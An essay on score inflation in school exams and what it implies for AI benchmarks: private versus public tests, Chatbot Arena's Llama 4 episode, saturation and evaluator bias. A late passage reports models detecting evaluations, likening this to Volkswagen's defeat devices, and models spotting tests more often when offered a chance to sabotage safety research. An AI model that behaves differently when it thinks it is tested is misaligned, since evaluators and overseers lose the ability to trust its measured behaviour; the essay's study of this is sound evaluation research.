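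After reallocation, exam scores can still accurately measure knowledge of the tested topics, but coaching makes them misleading even for those topics. Suppose an exam covers half of a mathematics course, and pupils gain 20 points on that half while losing 8 on the rest. The exam score rises by 20 points, but knowledge of the whole course rises by only 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 points. If half of the 20 points came from coaching, knowledge of the whole course rises by only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 point.

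### A district that changed tests

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district in the United States. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the study calls Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, after teachers had spent four years preparing classes for Test B, the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

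The district reported grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is the national median for pupils in the seventh month of third grade, when the district held its tests, and 0.1 is about a month of schooling. These are the mathematics results for the median school:

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
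| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

Part of the drop in 1987 came from Test B's newer norms, the national results that publishers use to convert marks into grade equivalents. The 1990 result on Test C was 3.7, with norms about as old as Test B's.

The median school gained six months on Test B in three years. Nobody gave Test C in 1987, so the gain on that test is unknown. But the schools scored 3.7 on an unfamiliar test in 1987 and 3.7 on a different unfamiliar test in 1990, which suggests that little or none of the gain carried over.

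About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allows a more direct comparison:

| Subject | Median national percentile, Test B | Median national percentile, Test C |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 51 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 |

The median school's reading score on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated. The gap between the two tests also varied greatly from school to school. In mathematics, five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one of them scored more than three years lower.

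The researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with new questions but the same design. The 136 pupils who took its mathematics section scored at the 78th percentile on both versions. New questions of the familiar kind showed no score inflation, just as a private copy of a benchmark can't show preparation for its categories. The result isn't conclusive, because the pupils took the parallel form a few weeks after the official test, and the extra practice could have hidden a small drop.

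A further test kept Test B's content but changed the format, with open-ended questions and some multiple-choice questions that had more than one right answer. After the researchers used two other districts to adjust for its difficulty, pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics than on Test B, and 7 points lower in reading. Some of what they had learned apparently depended on the format of the questions.

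Koretz later described the study as a randomised experiment. The researchers assigned tests to schools at random, but they didn't assign pressure to raise scores, so the design can't prove that pressure caused the gaps. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that the district and the tests are unidentified. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one still withdrew a few weeks before testing. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the study with the same tests, a problem that Kentucky's results don't have.

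### Kentucky's exam and the national assessment

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a state exam with financial rewards and sanctions for schools. Most of its questions required written answers or practical tasks. The legislature required the exam to follow the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils and has few consequences for schools.

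In two years, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state exam. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move the median pupil to about the 77th percentile of the original distribution. NAEP reading scores didn't rise, and Education Week (2008) reports that they fell slightly.

Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (RAND, 1998) found that over three years, mathematics scores in fourth and eighth grade rose about four times as much on Kentucky's exam as on NAEP, so roughly a quarter of the gain transferred. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996), Kentucky teachers and principals attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge.

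Kentucky was an extreme case. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year changes in state exam scores with those in NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. They used 628 pairs of changes, each for one state, grade and subject. State scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations and NAEP scores by 0.014. The difference varied over time, and between 2011 and 2013 state exams showed no larger gains than NAEP on average.

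Accountability may also have produced some real learning. Education Week (2011) describes a National Academies study which found that accountability programmes raised scores on outside tests by an average of about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a median pupil to about the 53rd percentile.

### A different syllabus or less effort

Results on two tests can differ because the tests cover different material, even if nobody has prepared for either. In the 1970s, when little depended on test scores, the scores of successive year groups of Iowa eighth-graders on one test fell nearly twice as fast as the scores those same students got on another test a year later.

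This explanation is weak for Kentucky, because the state had designed its exam to match NAEP. It also fits the district's mathematics results poorly. Test B gave the lower score when it was new, and Test C gave the lower score four years after the district had dropped it. If one test had simply covered harder material, it should have given the lower score both times.

A difference in syllabus may still explain the smaller national gap. According to reardon and colleagues, the gap could reflect score inflation or schools teaching what their state wants them to teach. In the second case, a gain confined to the state exam may be real progress on the state's syllabus but still mislead someone who wants a broader measure. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington, D.C., who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the capital, and expects the same mathematics from all of them, whatever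 their local standards were. In Education Week (2008), Koretz argues that even a test closely matched to the syllabus can produce inflated scores if teachers neglect important material that the test leaves out.

Pupils may also try less when nothing depends on the result. In the district, the parallel form of Test B carried no consequences either, and pupils did about as well on it as on the official test, so low effort is an unlikely cause of the gap with Test C. Nobody ran the same check in Kentucky, but the comparison there uses gains. If pupils made an equally weak effort on every NAEP test, their scores would be too low each year but could still rise. Effort would have had to fall between one NAEP test and the next to hide a large gain.

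### Questions that come back every year

*The roots of score inflation* (Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz, 2013) examined the mathematics exams of New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008 for opportunities for score inflation. Over those three years, New York's eighth-grade exam covered only 58% of the state's published standards, which list what pupils should learn, while the Massachusetts exam for the same grade covered 90%. Some of the covered standards counted far more than others, so a teacher could tell from past papers which topics to favour.

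The questions on a given topic were often predictable too. New York's standard on percentages mentioned tax, interest, commission and several other uses. The exams included 12 questions on it in five years, and 11 of them gave a starting amount and a percentage. Pupils then had to calculate either the percentage of that amount or the new total.

Another standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation. Four of the five questions on it in four years presented four powers of ten with multipliers and asked for the largest number. The choices might be 3.2 × 10⁵, 7.1 × 10⁴, 4.6 × 10⁵ and 9.9 × 10³. Koretz shows how a teacher could reduce such a question to two instructions:

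1. Keep the numbers with the largest small raised figure.
2. If more than one is left, choose the one that starts with the largest number.

A pupil can find the answer, 4.6 × 10⁵, without knowing what an exponent is. The method would still work if every question were secret until the morning of the exam.

New York published its questions after using them once, so teachers could study the patterns. Koretz cites later research by Jennings and Bearak, who found larger gains on questions about standards that had carried more weight in previous years. One would expect this if teachers were using the patterns, though it doesn't distinguish reallocation from coaching.

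Test makers have reasons to keep questions similar. Adapting an old question takes less work than inventing one, and surprises on an important exam can bring protests from parents and teachers. Similar questions also make results from different years easier to compare. Neal (2013) argues in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that the design features that make measurement reliable also give teachers opportunities to coach.

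### Audit questions inside the exam

A separate test such as NAEP can detect score inflation only where one already exists, and the objections about syllabus and effort apply to it. In 2010, Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed self-monitoring assessments, which build the check into the exam. Most questions keep their usual form. The others, called audit questions here, test the same syllabus through neglected topics or unfamiliar forms that teachers are unlikely to have anticipated.

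Suppose an exam has 40 usual questions and 10 audit questions. Two schools start with the same results, and both gain 15 points on the usual questions over the next three years:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual questions | 60% → 75% | 60% → 75% |
| Audit questions | 55% → 67% | 55% → 58% |
| Gain on audit questions | 12 points | 3 points |
| Share of the gain that transferred | 80% | 20% |

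School A's gain looks mostly real, and School B's mostly inflated. Their total scores, 73.4% and 71.6%, hardly show the difference, so the test makers would have to report the two kinds of question separately. They should also compare gains instead of levels, because both schools did 5 points worse on the audit questions at the start, which may only mean that those questions were harder.

Pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting and don't know which is which, so they have no reason to try less on the audit questions. Audit questions are difficult to write because they are no longer unexpected once teachers have seen them, so each exam needs new, equally hard ones. Ten questions are also too few to represent a syllabus, though test makers could give different pupils different audit questions and combine the results for a school or a state. Even then, they would miss any score inflation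 that came from features common to the usual and audit questions.

Koretz (2015) also proposes making the whole exam less predictable. Test makers would first agree on what the score should show, then vary both the topics and the incidental features of the questions from year to year. Koretz quotes the economist Eric Hanushek's more radical proposal to draw each pupil's questions at random from a large bank that covers all the relevant material. The bank could even be public, because preparing for all of it would mean learning the subject.

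These ideas have had little influence. In a 2020 post quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that the few attempts to redesign tests to reduce score inflation "have not affected practice".

### Pupils and models

Reallocation and coaching have counterparts in AI. The Apple researchers chose a fixed amount of training text to suit ten benchmarks, which resembles a school dropping untested topics. The newer language models' skill at multiple-choice questions resembles the result of coaching.

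The school research also suggests that a test should be rechecked once people have a reason to target it. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, endorse earlier work showing that evidence gathered when stakes are low can't justify using a test for accountability. Evidence about a benchmark calls for the same caution if it was gathered before developers began to target that benchmark.

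The size of the effect in schools can't be applied to AI, because models practise far more than pupils. At one minute per problem, a pupil would need 10,000 hours to work once through the mathematics problems that each model practised on in the test-task experiments. A developer can also generate exercises in question forms that a teacher would never have time to cover. Hanushek's public question bank would be a poor safeguard for AI tests, since a model might memorise much of it.

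A teacher has a fixed number of lessons, so extra time on one topic usually means less time on another. A developer with enough computing power, however, can add material on tested topics without removing anything else, or generate varied exercises for the whole syllabus. About a quarter of Kentucky's mathematics gains transferred, but because of this difference we can't use that figure to predict whether a model's gains will transfer less or more.

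Checking a finished model with a second test is easier than checking a class. Pupils get tired, may lose interest and can learn from the first test before they take the second. An evaluator can give a model a dozen different tests and start each one afresh. The evaluator still has to find questions that the developer's practice material didn't cover, which is hard without access to that material.

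## Private questions with a public design: a proposal and its rivals

Outside evaluators rarely see a developer's practice material, but they control how much the developer learns about the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose, as a general rule, keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, want a compromise between open benchmarks, whose questions end up in training data, and closed ones, which outsiders can't check.

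### Content and design

Truong and colleagues use "content" to mean the questions, the correct answers, the rule for deciding whether a model's answer is correct, and the method of combining the results into one score. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Under the proposal, the developers of a mathematics benchmark would publish a definition of the ability it tests, along with studies supporting the use of its scores. They would keep the problems, the marking rules and the weight of each topic private.

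The main reason for hiding the questions is to prevent contamination. Truong and colleagues cite an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old Codeforces problems and none of ten recent ones. Publishing the design is mainly a way to earn trust, because if a company says only that its test measures "general intelligence", customers can't tell whether it mostly measures programming or the recall of facts.

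Truong and colleagues don't specify in their definition whether categories belong to the public design, but when they compare benchmarks, they count public task categories towards the openness of the design. A benchmark that followed their proposal would therefore probably publish its categories. Keeping the questions private would protect its scores from memorisation, but developers could still prepare their models for the published categories.

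The paper is also inconsistent about whether scoring should be private. Its definition counts the scoring rules as private content, but elsewhere it lists scoring methods among the things to publish. This matters because one of the arguments for secrecy depends on hiding the scoring weights.

### The SAT, NIST and SEAL

Truong and colleagues take the SAT, a US university admissions test, as an established model. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues say that this secrecy prevents teaching to the test, but the research on school exams shows that teachers can coach pupils for secret questions of a predictable kind. The published studies are a better reason to trust the SAT, because if coaching made the scores meaningless, they should stop predicting grades,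 and universities could notice. An AI benchmark would need a similar outcome to check its scores against, such as success in real work.

Test questions are also harder to keep secret when AI models take the test. The developer of a commercial model can usually record every question, whereas few pupils can memorise an exam and pass it on. Truong and colleagues therefore want test makers to keep replacing private questions.

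NIST tests face-recognition software on photographs that it often keeps secret even after the test. It publishes its procedures and detailed results, including differences between demographic groups, and any company can enter. Public categories do less harm here than in most AI tests, because the software is tested on matching photographs of faces, which is what customers buy it to do. NIST also has no commercial interest in the results.

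SEAL is a set of rankings run by Scale AI, the company that commissioned GSM1k. Experts write unpublished questions in broad public categories such as coding and mathematics, and Scale AI may exclude a model whose developer could already have seen the questions. Scale AI describes its general method, but outsiders can't reproduce the results or examine the questions a model got wrong. The company also sells training data to some of the developers it ranks.

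None of the tests that Truong and colleagues examined fully matches their proposal. AILuminate comes close because its prompts and evaluator are hidden and its standard is public, but developers can still prepare for its twelve hazard categories.

### How uncertainty can spread effort

Truong and colleagues also rely on economic research about incentives. In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole field if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, worked out when similar reasoning holds. In their model, an employer wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks, but only the worker knows which task is easier. Applied to a developer, the argument runs as follows:

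1. A benchmark covers coding and medicine, which count equally. The developer has ten weeks to prepare, and each week adds either 3 points to the coding score or 2 points to the medicine score.
2. The developer spends all ten weeks on coding, which raises the total score by 15 points. Ten weeks on medicine would raise it by only 10.
3. The test maker now announces that a coin toss, held after the preparation, will decide whether coding counts for 90% of the total or for 10%. Ten weeks on coding would then add either 27 points or 3.
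4. Four weeks on coding and six on medicine would add 12 points whichever way the coin landed. A developer who dislikes risk may prefer this plan.

Preparing only for coding still gains more on average, 15 points compared with 12, so the coin toss works only if the developer dislikes risk enough. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known payment rule is better if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough, if the employer doesn't care enough about balance, or if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier. Even when uncertainty works, workers expect higher pay for bearing the risk.

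A developer who wants to rank first may even welcome the risk, because a gain of 27 points might win when a safe gain of 12 might never be enough.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these results depend on each model's assumptions. Some of the research they review found that secrecy can make an assessment less accurate if the assessor doesn't know what people believe about the hidden rule, and that it can favour groups that pool what they learn about the rule.

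### What hidden questions leave certain

Hiding only the questions creates some useful uncertainty within a category. Developers who don't know which arithmetic problems will appear have a reason to cover arithmetic broadly, as Bentham would have wanted. But hiding the questions creates almost no uncertainty about how much each category counts. Developers know, for example, that AILuminate tests its twelve hazards equally and doesn't test bias.

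The definition of private content would allow secret category weights, which could encourage developers to spread their effort over the published categories. But secret weights would give developers no reason to work on a category that can't appear in the test. They would also make the total score hard to interpret, because 80% could mostly reflect coding or mostly medicine. The test maker could solve that problem by publishing separate results for each category once the weights no longer needed to be secret.

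### Chatbot Arena: new prompts, known preferences

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows what can happen when most questions are new but developers know what earns a good score. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each AI model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and the probability that it beats model *j* is

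π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

LMArena estimates each model's strength from all the votes and converts it into a score. Memorised answers are of limited use, but a developer can train a model to write the kind of answer that visitors like.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick briefly reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts that the version Meta released to the public was different. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers, and users noticed that the public one lacked its emojis. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

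*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release of Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores tends to overstate a model's ability, because the best score is partly luck. If 27 identical models each had a score with a margin of error of 20 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

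Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap and that any developer may submit as many variants as LMArena has capacity to test. Identical models would be expected to have overlapping margins, but a developer can still gain an advantage by picking the highest of several noisy scores. Singh and colleagues didn't have the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Some of the variants may also have been truly better at pleasing visitors.

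To measure the effect of practice, the researchers trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. For ArenaHard, a language model compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Chatbot Arena data in the training mixture | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
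| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Chatbot Arena. MMLU is a poor check on this because its multiple-choice questions have little in common with conversation. Open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena would be a better check. The Arena's prompts were also less fresh than they seem, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise.

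The Decoder quotes the reply from Chatbot Arena's operators that it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. That is a fair defence for a company whose customers resemble the site's visitors, but those visitors include many software developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

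Truong and colleagues conclude from the case that test makers should hide the scoring rule too. Hiding the Bradley–Terry formula would have made little difference, because developers would still have known that people vote for answers they enjoy. Developers also need only the scores to choose the best of 27 variants. Singh and colleagues propose more direct remedies, such as publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

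### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

If developers prepare for known categories whether or not the questions are secret, private benchmarks might lose their usefulness about as quickly as public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably tell the best models apart. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores (*s*₁ and *s*₅) with the standard error of that gap (SE), a measure of how much it could vary by chance:

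*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the gap is large. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the gap was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone to prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four had been saturated, the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

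Even a larger sample would provide little evidence about overfitting. The best models may score alike because they have all mastered the task, in which case, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation is a sign of progress. The models may also be equally well prepared for the benchmark, or stuck at the same level. If only one developer's model had memorised the questions, it could score higher than the others and make the benchmark look less saturated.

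Akhtar and colleagues also make a debatable choice in their index: to stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. MATH-500 therefore counts as about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be about 0.14. Using the full number of questions moved 82% of the benchmarks into a different saturation band, although their order stayed similar. The formula includes test size, so the finding that larger tests are less saturated partly follows from how the index is defined.

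LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 even though the best models scored only about 79% on it. The top models still scored about the same despite the new questions, but the index can't show whether this was because they were equally able or equally prepared.

### Who checks a private test?

People who can't see the questions have to trust those who can. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) examine companies that sell training data and also run private tests. They use Scale AI as their example because its customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranked. Such a company could favour its clients deliberately or unintentionally. For example, experts who write a client's training examples and later judge models' answers may unintentionally prefer answers that resemble their own.

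Bansal and Maini simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for two data companies. Each model generated answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' responses to 805 other requests. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39.1% of the time. Changing the judge moved the result by almost 12 percentage points, even though no questions had leaked.

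The judges were language models, so human experts might show more bias or less. Bansal and Maini did not see this effect in SEAL's actual rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties to developers and that different organisations handle training and testing.

Keeping questions private also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Anyone could check the flaws OpenAI reported in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. Publishing a private benchmark's design only partly makes up for the secrecy, since outsiders can read the validity studies but can't repeat them. An independent auditor could examine the questions under a confidentiality agreement, though readers would then have to trust the auditor.

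### Full openness, full secrecy and false descriptions

Supporters of full openness, whose case Truong and colleagues summarise, argue that hidden material invites bias and favours people with privileged access. They would deal with contamination by continually adding new tests. Stanford's HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios, publishes nearly all its prompts, model answers and scoring programs. Openness works well for finding out why a model fails, and for models such as Olmo 3, whose training data outsiders can search. It is less useful for ranking commercial models with secret training data, because nobody can tell from a score on a public test alone how much they memorised.

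Other proposals would keep the test's design secret as well as its questions. A discussion announced by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, promoted private benchmarks that organisers continually refresh, with the claim that contamination "becomes impossible by design". That claim is too strong, because private questions can leak and training data can contain equivalent ones. Keeping the categories secret would still make it much harder to prepare for them deliberately, which the Stanford proposal doesn't try to do. However, a clinic would then know that a model scored 80% but not whether the test included medicine.

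An evaluator could also publish a vague or misleading description and have an auditor confirm that the real test is sound. Developers would then prepare for the wrong questions. The model might also find it harder to recognise the test, which matters if it behaves differently when tested. Ferrara compares such behaviour to that of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. In a study that Ferrara cites, Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

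A more realistic test can be harder for models to recognise without deceiving the public. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with ordinary tasks taken from the institute's own use of the product. They then showed models from 2025 a record of real use beside a record from the simulation and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

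The models still recognised tests more often when the task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Neither a realistic setting nor a vague description can disguise a task that would be unusual in real use. Souly and colleagues did not test whether hiding a description makes models less likely to recognise a test.

Once people know that some evaluators publish false descriptions, they also have less reason to believe accurate ones. Developers who wanted to fix real weaknesses would waste time on the wrong ones.

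### Drawing the categories at random

A test maker can publish a broad domain without revealing which parts of it the next test will cover. Suppose the test maker publishes a list of 40 medical specialties, then draws ten at random after developers have finished their models. Each specialty has a one-in-four chance of counting for a tenth of the score, so its expected weight is 2.5%, the same as if the test covered all 40. Developers therefore have a reason to prepare for every specialty, and a stronger one if they want to avoid risk.

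The average score on the ten randomly chosen specialties, unlike a score on ten hand-picked ones, estimates the average over all 40. If accuracy varies between specialties with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, however many questions each specialty has.

The test maker has to prepare questions for all 40 specialties or write them quickly after the draw. Models should be tested on the same ten specialties so that the comparison is fair, and a model finished after the draw becomes public needs a new draw. The result doesn't show how models would do on specialties missing from the list.

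### Revealing the categories after the test

Another possibility is to keep the categories secret until every model has taken the test, then publish them with sample questions. Developers then can't target the test's selection of categories, although they may guess some of them. The score is therefore better evidence of how a model handles tasks its developer did not prepare it for, much like the first results on a new ARC format. Once the categories are published, readers can decide whether they matter to them.

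The evaluator could cheat by choosing which categories to count after seeing the results. Depositing the list of categories with an independent auditor beforehand would prevent this. Even then, if the evaluator chose the categories by judgement instead of at random, the score supports a conclusion only about those categories.

This evidence is short-lived, because a developer can prepare the next model for the test as soon as the list is public. All the models in a comparison must be tested before then. Delayed disclosure is also a poor way to improve safety if developers have no other test, because they might learn only after release that a chatbot handles requests about self-harm badly.

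### Reserving categories for one use

A test maker can also keep a published core for regular comparisons and add a few secret categories to each round, then retire those secret categories afterwards. This is similar to using audit questions in self-monitoring school exams, but with entire categories instead of individual questions.

Comparing how much a newer model improves on an older one in the core and in the reserved categories can show whether progress extends beyond the categories developers could target. The comparison needs a reasonable number of reserved categories. Suppose the newer model gains 15 points on the core and 6 on the reserved categories. If gains vary between categories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over three categories has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

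Each round requires new categories and continued access to the older model. Test makers will probably use the most important categories first, so later rounds may have to rely on more obscure ones. Developers are less likely to have prepared for obscure categories, but these also matter less to users.
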